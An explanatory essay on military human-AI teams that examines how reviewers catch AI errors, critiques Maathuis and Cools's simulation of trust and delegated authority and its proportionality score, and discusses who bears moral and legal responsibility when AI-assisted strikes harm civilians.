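An AI that produces many options quickly can create work for the rest of the team. Suppose a human-only team produces three options, while the AI produces 90 in ten seconds, of which 70 per cent are valid. Someone then has to find the 27 that are not. A planner who spends 30 seconds on each option needs 45 minutes to check them all. If she checks only the first few, most of the extra options are of no use to her.

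DASH 3 followed in September, with Canada and Britain taking part. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that AI produced courses of action in tens of seconds, compared with minutes or tens of minutes for people. The best of several AI tools was faster and made fewer errors than military professionals, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

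This claim is important and may be true. But when the best of several tools is picked after a trial, it tends to look better than it is, because part of its lead may be luck. The human planners may also have been at a disadvantage, because the scenario involved several services and was of a kind that Air Force training does not typically cover. Wars produce unfamiliar problems too, though, so a tool that can handle them would be useful.

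The larger problem is that these figures mostly compare machines with people, while a commander who plans to use both also needs to know how good the plans were that people chose after seeing the AI's options. The team may have been better than either alone if the planners spotted most of the bad options, but it was only as good as the software if they accepted the first option on the list. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to know how many teams took part, who judged whether an option was valid, and how often the planners rejected valid and invalid options.

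Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commands the squadron that hosted DASH 2, said it showed that his unit could combine "rigorous testing" with realism, the U.S. Department of Defense reported. The realism is an advantage over an online survey about aircraft. It is hard to judge whether the testing was rigorous, because the percentages are given without the number of trials.

### How good results can hide a weak check

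In an invented example, an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. One reviewer catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones and another catches 30 per cent. Conditions then change, perhaps because the enemy starts using decoys, and 200 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong.

| Errors left after review | Routine conditions, 50 wrong | Changed conditions, 200 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who catches 80% | 10 | 40 |
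| Reviewer who catches 30% | 35 | 140 |

If a commander accepts up to 40 errors per 1,000, both reviewers meet that limit in routine conditions. After the change, the first reviewer still barely meets it, but the second leaves more than three times the allowed number of errors.

The weaker reviewer looks good in routine conditions because the AI is usually right. If neither reviewer rejects any correct recommendations, 99 per cent of the first team's final decisions are correct, compared with 96.5 per cent of the second's. The gap would be harder to see with a better AI system. If it made only ten wrong recommendations in 1,000, the first reviewer would miss two and the second would miss seven.

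An assessor also rarely sees all 1,000 decisions. If she audits a random 100 from each team, she should expect one error from the stronger reviewer's team and three or four from the weaker reviewer's. But in about one audit in six, the weaker reviewer's team would do at least as well as the stronger one's. If she instead plants 20 wrong recommendations, the stronger reviewer should catch about 16 and the weaker about six. With a pass mark of 11, the stronger reviewer would pass and the weaker would fail, each more than 98 per cent of the time. She learns more from the 20 planted errors than from 100 ordinary decisions because most ordinary decisions contain no error for the reviewer to catch.

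Each reviewer's catch rate may change with conditions, although the example assumes it stays the same. A sudden run of obvious mistakes could make the weaker reviewer more alert, and errors that arrive faster could overwhelm the stronger one. There is also evidence that good automation weakens the check over time. Lyell and Coiera, whose 2016 review Kahn and colleagues quote, reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A long run of good results could therefore be a reason to test the reviewer again.

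An assessor has to count both the errors a reviewer misses and the correct recommendations he rejects, as the aircraft experiments tried to do, and decide how serious each kind of mistake is. The catch rate covers only the first kind, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate and make the AI useless. If the stronger reviewer rejected one correct recommendation in ten, he would lose 95 of the 950 correct ones in routine conditions, and some of those might have been warnings of a real attack.

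### What to measure, and what would settle the matter

Trust is harder to measure than errors. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes three ways to measure it: physiological signals such as brain activity, questionnaires, and behaviour such as whether a person takes the system's advice. Behaviour is closest to what matters in an attack, but it is easy to misread. An analyst who accepts 95 per cent of a detector's boxes may be careless, or she may be checking every box of a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time. To tell which, the assessor has to compare how often she accepts correct boxes with how often she accepts wrong ones. A questionnaire can help explain a poor result, for example by showing that the analyst believes the detector works equally well in dust.

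Of these experiments, the one by van den Bosch and colleagues comes closest to examining both the team members' states of mind and the team's performance, since it measured trust, mental effort, understanding and results. It did not compare ways of handing over control. A military version could cut the video link during a mission, time how long the operator took to work out whether she or the drone was in control, and record her cognitive load at that moment.

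None of this proves that such measures are better than past results at predicting which teams will fail, and the Dutch result is a reason for caution. A fair test would need to follow many teams doing the same task through a change in conditions.

The researchers would first record each team's results in routine work. They would also measure how many planted errors the reviewer caught, how many correct recommendations she rejected, how she coped with handovers and how much she said she trusted the system. They would then write down two predictions of how often each team would fail under harder conditions, one based on past results alone and one that added these internal measures. Next, they would introduce decoys, bad weather or jamming and count the failures. The experiment would show that the internal view is useful if the second set of predictions was clearly more accurate, including for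 teams whose data the researchers had not used to derive the prediction rule.

If the two sets were equally accurate, the internal measures would have added work without improving prediction. The test should also judge each measure separately, because an average would hide differences between them. For example, planted errors might predict failure well while questionnaires didn't predict it at all.

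For known dangers such as dust, testing how well each team performs in those conditions might work just as well and cost less. The researchers should base a third prediction on such tests, then expose the teams to a problem that no earlier trial included, such as a new type of decoy. If reviewers who had caught planted errors in ordinary footage also coped better with the new decoy, armed forces would have good reason to pay for the internal measures.

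## A simulation of trust and authority inside a team

In 2025, Maathuis and Cools published the kind of computer model that the European Defence Agency's human factors specialists call for. It simulates a military planner and an AI adviser preparing a cyber-attack over one hour, and calculates how trust, workload and authority change between them.

They built it as an alternative to the external view, which could miss, for example, that the adviser had gradually taken over the planner's decisions. They argue that such changes affect both the team's success in combat and its compliance with the law.

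### Stocks, flows and feedback loops

The model uses *system dynamics*, a method for simulating quantities that influence one another over time. A *stock* is a quantity that can build up or run down, and a *flow* is the rate at which it does so. Suppose the drone-video detector draws 12 boxes a minute and the analyst checks 10. Her backlog of unchecked boxes is a stock that grows by two a minute, so after half an hour she is 60 boxes behind.

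A *feedback loop* is a closed chain of causes and effects. *Modelling Human Attributes in Autonomous Systems Operations* (Wang and Kosowski, 2019), a review for Australia's defence science agency, distinguishes *reinforcing* loops, which amplify a change, from *balancing* loops, which counteract it. A backlog can set off either. If the analyst was bored, more work may sharpen her attention, so she checks faster and the backlog shrinks. If she was overloaded, more work slows her down and the backlog grows faster. An assessor who tested her only on a quiet day would see the balancing loop and might wrongly assume that it also works during an attack.

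Unlike a backlog, which is easy to count, trust and awareness have no agreed unit. Wang and Kosowski call such quantities "soft" variables and argue for including them anyway, because leaving trust out of a model amounts to assuming it has no effect. The argument is fair, but a guessed value can also be wrong, and in an equation it looks as precise as a measured one.

### The six equations

Maathuis and Cools use six stocks. Human expertise is the planner's knowledge of the mission, and AI competence is the adviser's accuracy in the current situation. The other four are shared situation awareness, the planner's trust in the adviser, the adviser's delegated authority and the planner's cognitive load. The table gives the printed equation for how fast each one changes.

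| Stock | Rate of change | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Human expertise, H | α₁F_HA − β₁C | Feedback from the AI raises it, and cognitive load lowers it |
| AI competence, A | α₂F_AH − β₂σ | Feedback from the planner raises it, and an uncertain environment lowers it |
| Shared situation awareness, S | γ₁F_sync − γ₂Δ | Exchanging updates raises it, and gaps in what a member can observe lower it |
| Trust, T | δ₁PG − δ₂EQ | It depends on the AI's performance compared with the planner's, with a brake on poorly justified advice |
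| Delegated authority, U | k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ | Trust and shared awareness raise it, and uncertainty lowers it |
| Cognitive load, C | θ₁TR − θ₂(1 − U) | Incoming tasks (TR) raise it, and handing work to the AI is supposed to lower it |

The numbered Greek letters and the three *k*s are coefficients that set the strength of each influence. The symbol σ stands for uncertainty in the environment. Maathuis and Cools do not define PG and EQ, but from their explanation they seem to mean "performance gap" and "explanation quality".

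To run the model, a computer starts with a value for each stock, calculates the six rates, uses them to update every stock over a small time step, and repeats. A change in trust therefore affects authority at the next step, and the new authority affects cognitive load at the step after that.

Most of the equations are plausible as rough sketches, but the first slightly overstates the effect of load. If load outweighs feedback in that equation, the planner loses expertise she already had. A hectic hour might keep her from learning or from using what she knows, but it is unlikely to erase that knowledge.

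Maathuis and Cools describe five loops, labelled R for reinforcing and B for balancing:

| Loop | What happens |
|---|---|
| R1, co-learning | Better explanations from the AI help both members learn faster |
| R2, trust and performance | An AI that does better than expected gains authority and data, which may improve it further |
| B1, adjustable autonomy | Rising uncertainty lowers the AI's authority |
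| B2, multi-layered control | More authority for the AI brings more supervision, more accountability reviews and more demands for explanation |
| B3, cognitive load safety | If the planner is overloaded, the AI loses authority and new tasks arrive more slowly |

These loops serve four design dimensions. *Adjustable autonomy* covers the AI's authority and uses B1 and B3. *Bidirectional feedback* is the exchange of information between planner and AI, through R1 and R2. *Collaborative decision-making* concerns the quality of their joint decisions, which depends on expertise, competence, awareness and load. *Multi-layered control* means continuous oversight and accountability, through B2. This dimension is the closest to responsibility but the hardest to check, because it also relies on "oversight pressure" and "accountability delays", which have no printed equations.

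B1 is also an incomplete loop, because uncertainty lowers authority but none of the six equations makes uncertainty depend on authority. B1 depends entirely on the authority equation having the right coefficients.

### Adjustable autonomy

Adjustable autonomy means a system's delegated authority can change during a task. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) lists three possible triggers: an instruction from the user, an algorithm that responds to task demands, and signs of the user's mental state, such as fatigue. The drone-video team's analyst might tell the detector to discard low-scoring boxes by itself. The software might also hand that work back to her when dust thickens, or take on more of it when she seems tired.

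The model's formula adjusts authority continuously, but real permissions usually come in steps. An adviser, for example, is either allowed to remove a target from the list or not. A planner could not tell from an authority value of 0.20 what the adviser is allowed to do. Anyone using the formula in a real planning cell would have to assign a set of permissions to each range of values and show the planner when one set replaced another.

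Changing who is in charge also has a cost, which *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) includes in its mathematical model. The model compares the expected future cost of leaving the machine in control with that of giving control to a person, and accounts for the person's tendency to intervene. If the person would do only slightly better, the machine keeps control. If she would do clearly better, she is likely to take over on her own initiative, and if her advantage is larger still, both sides agree to the handover. Once she has control, she gives it up only by mutual agreement.

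According to *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025), some older frameworks for robot teams make a similar trade-off, weighing better decisions against the harm from miscoordination, and they have improved the performance of single operators who supervise several robots.

Maathuis and Cools's printed equations include no penalty for switching authority, so in their model it could move back and forth every few minutes without anyone losing track of who decides what. That can be unrealistic, as it was for the European Defence Agency's drone operator, who lost her video just as the drone took over.

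### An hour of planning

In the use case, a fictional joint force wants to get aircraft past the air defences of a coastal city. It plans to exploit a software flaw that the defenders don't know about and disable the air defence network's command servers for 60 minutes. The attack would require no bombs, but because the city's military and civilian services share infrastructure, it could cut hospitals' data links and disrupt the control of shipping.

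The planner and the AI adviser have one hour to assess proportionality, meaning whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. The adviser supplies graphs of the possible outcomes of different choices, with confidence ranges. The planner labels the civilian systems at risk and the ethical limits on the attack.

| Quantity | Starting value |
|---|---|
| Human expertise | 0.50 |
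| AI competence | 0.40 |
| Shared situation awareness | 0.25 |
| Trust | 0.40 |
| Delegated authority | 0.20 |
| Cognitive load | 0.30 |
| Uncertainty in the environment | 0.35 |
| Quality of the AI's explanations | 0.75 |
| Quality of the planner's labels | 0.65 |

The team starts with a moderately skilled planner, a slightly weaker adviser and poor shared awareness. Maathuis and Cools set the authority coefficients at 0.45 for trust, 0.35 for shared awareness and 0.25 for uncertainty.

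In the first half hour, feedback improves the planner's expertise, the AI's competence and their shared picture of the situation. The AI's authority rises gradually, the planner's load stays below the overload threshold, and the proportionality score stays slightly above zero. Then trust collapses faster than the oversight loop can reduce the AI's authority, which then drops abruptly. The military advantage score depends partly on that authority, so it falls sharply and becomes negative. Expected civilian harm remains high.

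The proportionality score is positive for only 44 per cent of the planning window, or about 26 minutes. Maathuis and Cools treat this as failing the legal criterion, so the team must abandon the attack, plan it again or delay it until there are better safeguards. They also state that the score stayed positive for the first 30 minutes, which does not quite match the 26, though 30 may be a round figure.

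An outside assessor who checked the score at minute 20 and again at minute 50 would see it change from acceptable to unacceptable without knowing why. She might look for new information about the hospitals when the cause was a loss of trust. This example illustrates the argument for looking inside the team but cannot prove it, because Maathuis and Cools wrote the equations so that trust affects authority and authority affects the score. A loss of trust was therefore always likely to matter.

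### Does authority fall when uncertainty rises?

The authority equation is the only one with published coefficients, so readers can check it with a calculator. At the start of the hour, it gives

0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.18.

The result is positive, so authority rises. If trust and awareness stay at their starting values, authority falls only if uncertainty exceeds 1.07. The other quantities appear to run from 0 to 1, and if uncertainty does too, it can never get that high.

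Maathuis and Cools state that authority "must fall whenever uncertainty spikes". The table shows what the printed equation does instead.

| Situation | Trust | Shared awareness | Uncertainty | Rate of change of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the hour | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 | +0.18 |
| Uncertainty doubles | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.70 | +0.09 |
| Uncertainty reaches 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.00 | +0.02 |
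| Trust disappears | 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Trust disappears after awareness has improved | 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| Trust drops and uncertainty doubles | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.70 | −0.04 |

Under the printed equation, a spike in uncertainty slows the rise in authority but does not reverse it unless trust or shared awareness is also lower. If a planner lost all trust in the AI adviser, the adviser's authority would stay the same, or even grow if their shared awareness had improved in the meantime. This is difficult to reconcile with the simulation, in which the AI abruptly loses its authority when trust collapses. With uncertainty at 0.35, the equation could produce that fall only if shared awareness also dropped below its starting level.

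The other half of the stated rule is that authority may rise only as trust and awareness converge. The equation does not enforce this either, because it adds trust and awareness, so a high value of one can make up for a low value of the other. With trust at 0.90 and no shared awareness, authority would rise at a rate of 0.32. The planner would then be relying heavily on an adviser whose picture of the battle has nothing in common with hers, which is when the adviser should have the least authority. Multiplying trust by awareness would be safer, because the product is zero if either is zero.

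Maathuis and Cools may have meant the formula to give the level that authority should move towards, rather than the rate at which it changes. The formula works much better that way. At the start, the AI's authority would drift from 0.20 towards 0.18. It would rise as trust and awareness improved, fall towards 0.09 if uncertainty doubled, and fall towards zero if trust disappeared. This fits the description of the simulation fairly well, but the paper prints the formula as a rate, so this reading is only a guess.

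The code may also contain limits that the paper omits. Maathuis and Cools mention an "autonomy clamp" that caps civilian harm, but it doesn't appear in the six equations. A separate instruction to cut authority when uncertainty passes a threshold would make the simulation follow the stated rule. Its behaviour would then come from that instruction, and readers would need to know the threshold to judge the result.

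The coefficients also need a unit of time. If the rate of 0.18 is per minute, the AI would have full authority in less than five minutes. If it is per hour, its authority would reach only 0.38 by the end of the planning window. Only the hourly rate resembles the cautious rise that Maathuis and Cools report.

### Two other equations that look wrong

The equation for cognitive load has a similar problem. Maathuis and Cools explain that its second term represents the work that autonomy takes off the planner, and that 1 − U is the share she still does by hand. But the equation subtracts that share. It subtracts 0.80 times the coefficient when the AI's authority is 0.20, and only 0.20 times the coefficient when authority is 0.80. The planner's workload therefore rises faster when the AI has more authority and she does less by hand.

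An experiment with simulated rescue robots supports the explanation but not the printed equation. *Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust*, by Gao, Clare and colleagues, reports that operators took manual control when they lost trust in the software directing the robots. Those who used manual control most often reported a higher workload and performed no better than those who used it moderately. Those who rarely used it performed worst.

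The sign is more likely a misprint than intentional, because Maathuis and Cools present the term as a reduction in workload. More autonomy can still increase workload, because someone has to supervise it, and loop B2 includes this effect.

Correcting the sign would reveal a problem with loop B3, which takes authority away from the AI when the planner is overloaded. If the AI had been reducing her workload, she would get that work back when she was least able to do it. B3 also slows the arrival of new tasks, which may offset this in a planning office. That effect would not help a Patriot crew under attack, because the enemy decides how many missiles to launch.

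EQ has a minus sign in the trust equation. If EQ means explanation quality, which starts at 0.75, then better explanations reduce trust, even when they show that the adviser is right. An explanation should reduce trust in some cases, such as when it reveals that the adviser has overlooked a hospital.

Studies usually find the opposite. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, cites a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Hancock and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.45 between trust and a group of robot attributes that includes transparency. The robot's performance correlated more strongly with trust, at 0.60, which supports the first term of Maathuis and Cools's equation.

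The minus sign makes sense if EQ instead means how much is missing from the explanations. But if PG is the AI's competence minus the planner's expertise, it starts at −0.10, so both terms would reduce trust from the first minute, whereas Maathuis and Cools describe a later collapse. PG may instead compare the AI's performance with what the planner expected, as loop R2 does. Definitions of EQ and PG would resolve both questions.

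A related project, *Responsible Human-AI Teaming in Military Operations Model* (2026), is an *ontology*, a formal description of concepts and how they relate. It covers autonomy, feedback loops and trust, and is a step towards agreed definitions. Such definitions would make models easier to compare but would not show which model is right.

### How strong is the evidence?

Maathuis and Cools conclude that the model is effective because it reproduces expected military behaviour, such as taking authority away from the AI under uncertainty. This is weak support, since they designed the model to behave this way and the printed authority equation mostly does not do so. They ran one hypothetical scenario, chose the coefficients themselves and used no data from real planners. The 44 per cent could easily have been 20 or 70 with other reasonable coefficients, and they report no runs showing how much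 it varies.

An earlier MIT model shows what stronger evidence looks like. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, simulated one operator who supervises several unmanned vehicles as they search an area. In that model, as Wang and Kosowski explain, trust moves towards the capability that the operator sees in the automation:

change in trust = (perceived capability − trust) ÷ time that trust takes to change.

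Suppose perceived capability is 0.80, trust is 0.40 and the time constant is ten minutes. Trust first rises by 0.04 a minute, then more slowly as it approaches perceived capability, and it never passes 0.80. The equation has a clear unit of time and needs no unstated cap on trust.

Clare compared the model with three sets of experimental data. He had used the first to help build the model, the second came from the same simulator under different conditions, and the third came from a different simulator with rescue robots. He also tried extreme values. For example, when he made the automation search at 12 times its normal speed, the area searched stopped at 100 per cent, as it should. He had to cap workload artificially, but he disclosed the cap and explained why.

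He then used the model to predict the results of a new experiment. People who often played video games tended to trust the automation too much. Gamers he had primed to start with less trust performed 10 per cent better than those primed to start with more, and the model accurately predicted the effect of this priming.

This is some of the best evidence that an internal measure can be useful. The team's overall results would have shown that some operators did worse, but not that their initial trust needed to change. The evidence is still limited to simulated searches. Wang and Kosowski note that nearly all the models they reviewed came from one group at MIT, and that the coefficients were specific to each case. A ministry therefore could not use Clare's figures to model an attack on air defences.

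In Kalluri's simulation of teams of two to ten people and robots, average trust was highest, at 73.2, in a scenario with an unreliable robot, where the team succeeded at only 33.4 per cent of its tasks. The most productive scenario had the lowest trust, 38.2. Maathuis and Cools call their trust variable "trust calibration", but their authority equation uses only the amount of trust, so it would give an unreliable adviser more authority just because the planner trusted it. A better equation would compare trust with the AI's actual competence, which is already one of the model's six stocks.

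Kalluri's results also warrant caution. His model matched the meta-analysis's ranges for only four of eight influences on trust, and he says the meta-analysis covers 69 studies in one place and 142 in another. The meta-analysis found that failures reduce trust about one and a half times as much as successes build it, but in his simulation trust losses were smaller than gains overall because the team kept repairing trust. How fast trust collapses may therefore depend on what the team does after a mistake. Maathuis and Cools did not measure that speed, although their result depends heavily on it.

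The simulation would have benefited from even a few expert reviewers. *Decision support model for effects estimation and proportionality assessment for targeting* (2020) drew on real and virtual cyber operations, interviews and focus groups, then presented two use cases to four experts with technical and military backgrounds. A review by four people cannot show that a model predicts anything, but a similar group could probably have spotted that more autonomy was increasing the planner's workload in the simulation.

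### Can a number represent the legal test?

The model's proportionality score is basically flawed because it makes military advantage depend partly on the AI's authority. The advantage of disabling an air-defence network is that aircraft can get through, and this does not shrink when the planner takes a decision back from the software. Yet in the simulation, the attack becomes disproportionate largely because the AI loses authority, while the target and the hospitals stay the same. More worryingly, a commander could make an attack look more proportionate by giving the AI more authority.

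Maathuis and Cools could reply that an AI plans faster, so taking away its authority might make the force miss its chance. That can be true, but the model should then include planning time and reduce the advantage only if the aircraft would arrive too late. A loss of trust is also a good reason to doubt the adviser's estimate of civilian harm. The planner should then check the estimate again, and the result could be better or worse.

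The 44 per cent does not correspond to anything in the law either. The law concerns what the commander expects when deciding on the attack, so the share of the previous hour with a positive score is irrelevant. If the score was positive for 59 minutes and fell in the last one because the planner discovered a hospital, the attack should not go ahead. It might be allowed after 50 minutes of negative scores if the score then rose because the planners found a way to spare the hospital.

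A single score also has to put military advantage and civilian harm on a common scale, though they have none. Suppose a model rates an attack's military advantage at 0.60 and its civilian harm, all of it involving a hospital's data links, at 0.55. The score is +0.05 and the attack seems lawful. If another analyst gives the hospital links 10 per cent more weight, the harm rises to 0.605 and the attack seems unlawful. The law prohibits "excessive" harm but doesn't specify how to weigh a hospital's data links against a gap in air defences. Someone has to choose the weights before the simulation starts, and in doing so makes most of the legal judgement.

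A team preparing the attack would also have to consider circumstances the score omits. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) recommends judging an AI system's results in light of the current situation, by weighing the threats the system detects against the risks of the proposed response. According to the paper, this would usually involve some human control.

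*System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis, 2026) takes a more transparent approach. The model rates civilian injury, civilian deaths and military advantage as low, medium or high, and records whether the attack damages civilian objects. A table based on expert rules labels each of the 54 possible combinations proportionate or disproportionate. Military advantage is a separate input, so it no longer depends on how much authority an AI has.

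Of the 54 combinations, 34 count as proportionate when only physical harm is considered, and 30 when psychological harm is included. A lawyer can identify the four that changed and object to any of them, which is much easier than objecting to a coefficient. But the categories are broad, and "medium" deaths could cover very different numbers of people.

The simulation adds less than its statistics make it seem. Maathuis draws the inputs at random, and the basic model has no feedback from its results to later inputs, so the fall of about seven percentage points comes directly from the four changed rows in the table. Maathuis reports that the difference is statistically significant, but this mainly shows that the simulation ran enough cases to detect a difference already in the table. Maathuis also writes that higher military advantage pushes the result towards "disproportionate", which is backwards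 and may be another slip.

Maathuis tested extreme conditions, such as an attack with no military advantage, and varied the inputs to see how the results changed, but still recommends calibrating the model with data from past attacks and more expert judgement. The 2026 model covers the law better than the earlier model, but it no longer shows what happens inside the team because it has no variables for trust, workload or delegated authority.

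### What the 2025 model can still do

A model can be useful before anyone has shown that its predictions are right, because writing a rule as an equation can reveal that the rule does not work. Once the rule "authority must fall when uncertainty spikes" has coefficients, anyone can calculate that authority keeps rising, a flaw that is hard to see in the wording of a policy document. Before giving an AI adviser any authority, a ministry could set uncertainty to its maximum, trust to zero or the planner's load to its limit, and check whether the rule still works as intended.

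The checks should come before the improvements that Maathuis and Cools propose. They want to connect the model to live risk data so that its uncertainty value follows events. With the printed equation, a sudden warning about a hospital would reach the model immediately, but the AI would keep gaining authority.

The simulation also suggests measuring the delay between a planner losing trust in an AI adviser and the AI losing authority. Researchers could plant an error in the AI's output during an exercise, then record when the planner stopped relying on it and when its permissions changed. If she stopped after two minutes and the permissions changed after ten, the AI would have kept its authority for eight minutes after she stopped relying on it. The delay might not affect the finished plan, so an assessor who looked only at the plan could miss it.

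With a corrected set of equations, researchers could also compare designs. For example, they could simulate both a gradual and a sudden withdrawal of authority 1,000 times, each time with different plausible coefficients. If gradual withdrawal produced less overload in 950 of the runs, the choice of design would depend little on the guessed coefficients. If it did so in only 520, researchers would need to find out which coefficient determined the result and measure it with real planners before choosing.

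## Who answers for civilian harm caused by a human-AI team

When an attack based on a wrong AI recommendation kills civilians, the deaths alone do not show who should answer for them. One person chose the training data, another designed the screen, a commander set the pace and an operator approved the target. Investigators have to take the internal view after the event and find out what each of them knew and could have changed.

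### Bad, mad and cooked

*Bad, Mad, and Cooked* (Devitt, 2022) builds on the common explanation that "a few bad apples" are responsible when soldiers kill civilians. Bad apples kill civilians deliberately, while mad apples have lost the ability to make sound decisions in war. Devitt adds cooked apples, good soldiers placed in conditions where they can hardly act well. Others then blame them unfairly, or they blame themselves.

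She builds on Neta Crawford's 2013 book about civilian deaths in America's wars. Crawford distinguishes genuine accidents, deaths that commanders foresee and accept as proportionate, and systemic deaths, which result from an armed force's rules, procedures and training, and argues that militaries often treat systemic deaths as accidents. For example, if a detector misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier once, the resulting deaths may be an accident. But if it misidentifies one bus in 20 in dusty conditions and the army keeps using it in those conditions, the later deaths are systemic, although each may look like an accident to the crew involved.

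Devitt does not oppose AI in targeting. She cites a review of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm that identified four ways AI could help. It could warn that civilians have entered an area, detect changes in a scene since planners estimated the harm, flag that a crew is following the wrong vehicle, and recognise protective symbols such as those on hospitals.

### When a person deserves blame

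On Devitt's account, a person is morally blameworthy for a harm if their action was a significant cause of it and was faulty. The fault can be intentional, reckless (they foresaw the harm and did nothing to prevent it) or negligent (they never considered that harm was likely). They must also have known the situation, been able to intervene and been free to make their own decision. Being misinformed excuses them unless they kept themselves from finding out. For example, an analyst who never received a warning about dust has this excuse unless she had switched the warning off because it annoyed her.

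Working conditions can undermine all three requirements. A cropped image limits what the analyst knows, a ten-second deadline limits what she can do, and a commander who praises fast approvals makes her less free to refuse. Devitt worries that language models make this worse, because a fluent explanation is easy to accept even if it leaves out the model's limits.

Devitt's main example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software kept reclassifying Herzberg and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact, while the test driver was looking at her phone. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a year earlier and had also made the safety settings less sensitive. In Devitt's account, the law held the driver solely liable.

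Devitt accepts that the driver could have prevented the death by watching the road. But decades of research had shown that people's attention wanders when they monitor a machine that rarely fails. The driver neglected a basic duty, but Uber had made that neglect more likely, so it seems unfair to blame only one of them.

### Workplace hazards

To find such conditions before anyone dies, Devitt uses a scorecard that researchers made for workplace safety in New South Wales, Australia. It lists risks that AI creates for workers, and she adds military examples.

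One risk is using AI outside its intended scope. An army might buy a surveillance tool that detects civilians passing through a target area, then use it to target everyone who moves there. The tool would be as accurate as before, so an accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

Another risk is that staff cannot check an AI system's output. In Devitt's example, the system turns incoming intelligence into recommended orders, which staff send through the chain of command unverified. Each recipient may then assume that someone else has checked the orders.

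The scorecard draws on research showing that demanding jobs are more stressful when workers have little control over the timing and pace. This evidence is useful for designing an analyst's queue, but the scorecard protects workers, whose interests can differ from those of civilians. Devitt suggests that AI could limit how much disturbing material operators see. That might spare an analyst some distress, but could hide the children standing beside a truck.

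She has good reason to want operators protected. Some become detached and stop feeling responsible, while others suffer *moral injury*, psychological harm from feeling they have acted against their own ethics. How guilty an operator feels is not a reliable guide to blame, since a careless analyst may feel nothing and a careful one may feel guilty for years.

British case law also gives some support for acting early. According to *Smith v Ministry of Defence*, a 2013 Supreme Court judgment that Devitt quotes, courts can more easily find fault with decisions made before deployment about training or equipment than with decisions made in battle. The case concerned the ministry's duty to its own soldiers, so it would not help civilian victims directly.

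### A strike on a bus

Suppose software that analyses drone video recommends vehicles to attack in a dusty district. It marks a bus as a troop carrier with a score of 94 per cent. The operator approves the recommendation after eight seconds, the commander orders the strike, and 14 passengers die.

| Person | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | In dust, the software mistook one bus in 20 for a troop carrier | The training data, and whether the software makes recommendations in dust |
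| Integrator, who connected the software to the unit's systems | The developer's test result, and that the unit worked in dust | The screen, which showed a cropped image and a score but no warning |
| Commander | Operators had ten seconds per vehicle; nobody had told him about the buses | The pace, the number of operators and whether to use the software |
| Operator | What the screen showed | Her approval; she could also request the full video, which took three minutes |

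*Causal responsibility* concerns what caused the deaths. All four people contributed, and if any one of them had acted differently, the passengers would probably have lived. The software also contributed to the deaths, although it cannot answer for them.

*Moral responsibility* concerns who deserves blame. The integrator seems most blameworthy, because they knew about the error and the dust and still left the warning off the screen. The developer reported the error, which is a partial defence, but could have stopped the software from making recommendations in dust. The commander was negligent if he never asked how long a proper check takes. The operator had little information and time, but she shares the blame if she could see that the image was too blurred to identify the vehicle and approved the recommendation anyway.

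*Legal responsibility* depends on the court and the charge. The law of armed conflict requires feasible precautions, and waiting three minutes for the video was probably feasible if the vehicle threatened nobody. The state may therefore have broken the law. Convicting an individual of a war crime would be harder, because prosecutors generally have to prove what the accused intended or knew. Devitt notes that the bar for proving intention is very high.

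*Command responsibility* is the duty that comes with authority over others. According to a 2020 article by Miller, which Devitt cites, commanders must take "necessary and reasonable measures" to prevent and suppress violations by their forces. The commander of the strike controlled the pace, so the operator's approval alone does not excuse him. However, a criminal court would normally also need to find that his subordinates had committed a crime, and an honest mistake by the operator may not be one.

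If the integrator had displayed a clear warning about dust and the operator had ignored it, much of the moral blame would move to her, even though the bus, the deaths and the log entry recording her approval would be the same.

### The people in the middle

In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) argue that armed forces and researchers neglect integrators. When a system fails, people usually blame a design fault or a user's error. They point out that even the summary of NATO's 2021 AI strategy mentions integration only in connection with making systems work together.

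They describe duties that begin before the software exists. Integrators should tell developers how and where people will use the system, and tell users what is feasible. During development, integrators help make sure the data suit the task. They then fit the system in with existing procedures and other sources of intelligence, and users learn to interpret its output. After that, the system needs maintenance, updates and a plan for shutting it down in an emergency.

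Müller and colleagues use the Battle of Midway in 1942 to illustrate the harm poor integration can do. The Japanese navy kept using the same codeword for a location. American codebreakers suspected that it meant Midway, so they arranged a false message about a water shortage there. The Japanese repeated the news using the codeword, which confirmed the suspicion. Better training could have taught the code's users to vary their codewords.

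The 2025 argument concerns decisions to go to war. An integrator's failure is easier to trace in a single strike, because investigators can often establish that a vehicle was a bus, while nobody can establish what would have happened if a country had not started a war. The bus example supports the argument, since only the integrator had both pieces of information.

In practice, a supplier's engineer, a ministry official and a staff officer may each do part of the integrator's job. Naming one of them as the integrator would help only if that person could delay the system's use. An integrator who asked for a warning and was overruled by a superior has largely done their duty, and the superior should answer for the decision.

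### The responsibility gap

Some argue that AI creates *responsibility gaps* because blame requires knowledge and control. The software may make a particular error that its developer could not predict, because it learned its behaviour from data. The commander may have been unable to inspect the software's reasoning, and the operator may have had no time to check. On this argument, none of them would then deserve blame, and punishing the software makes no sense.

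Some of this problem is older than modern AI. Devitt cites Nissenbaum, who in 1996 listed four ways computers obscure accountability: many people contribute, software has bugs, people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it.

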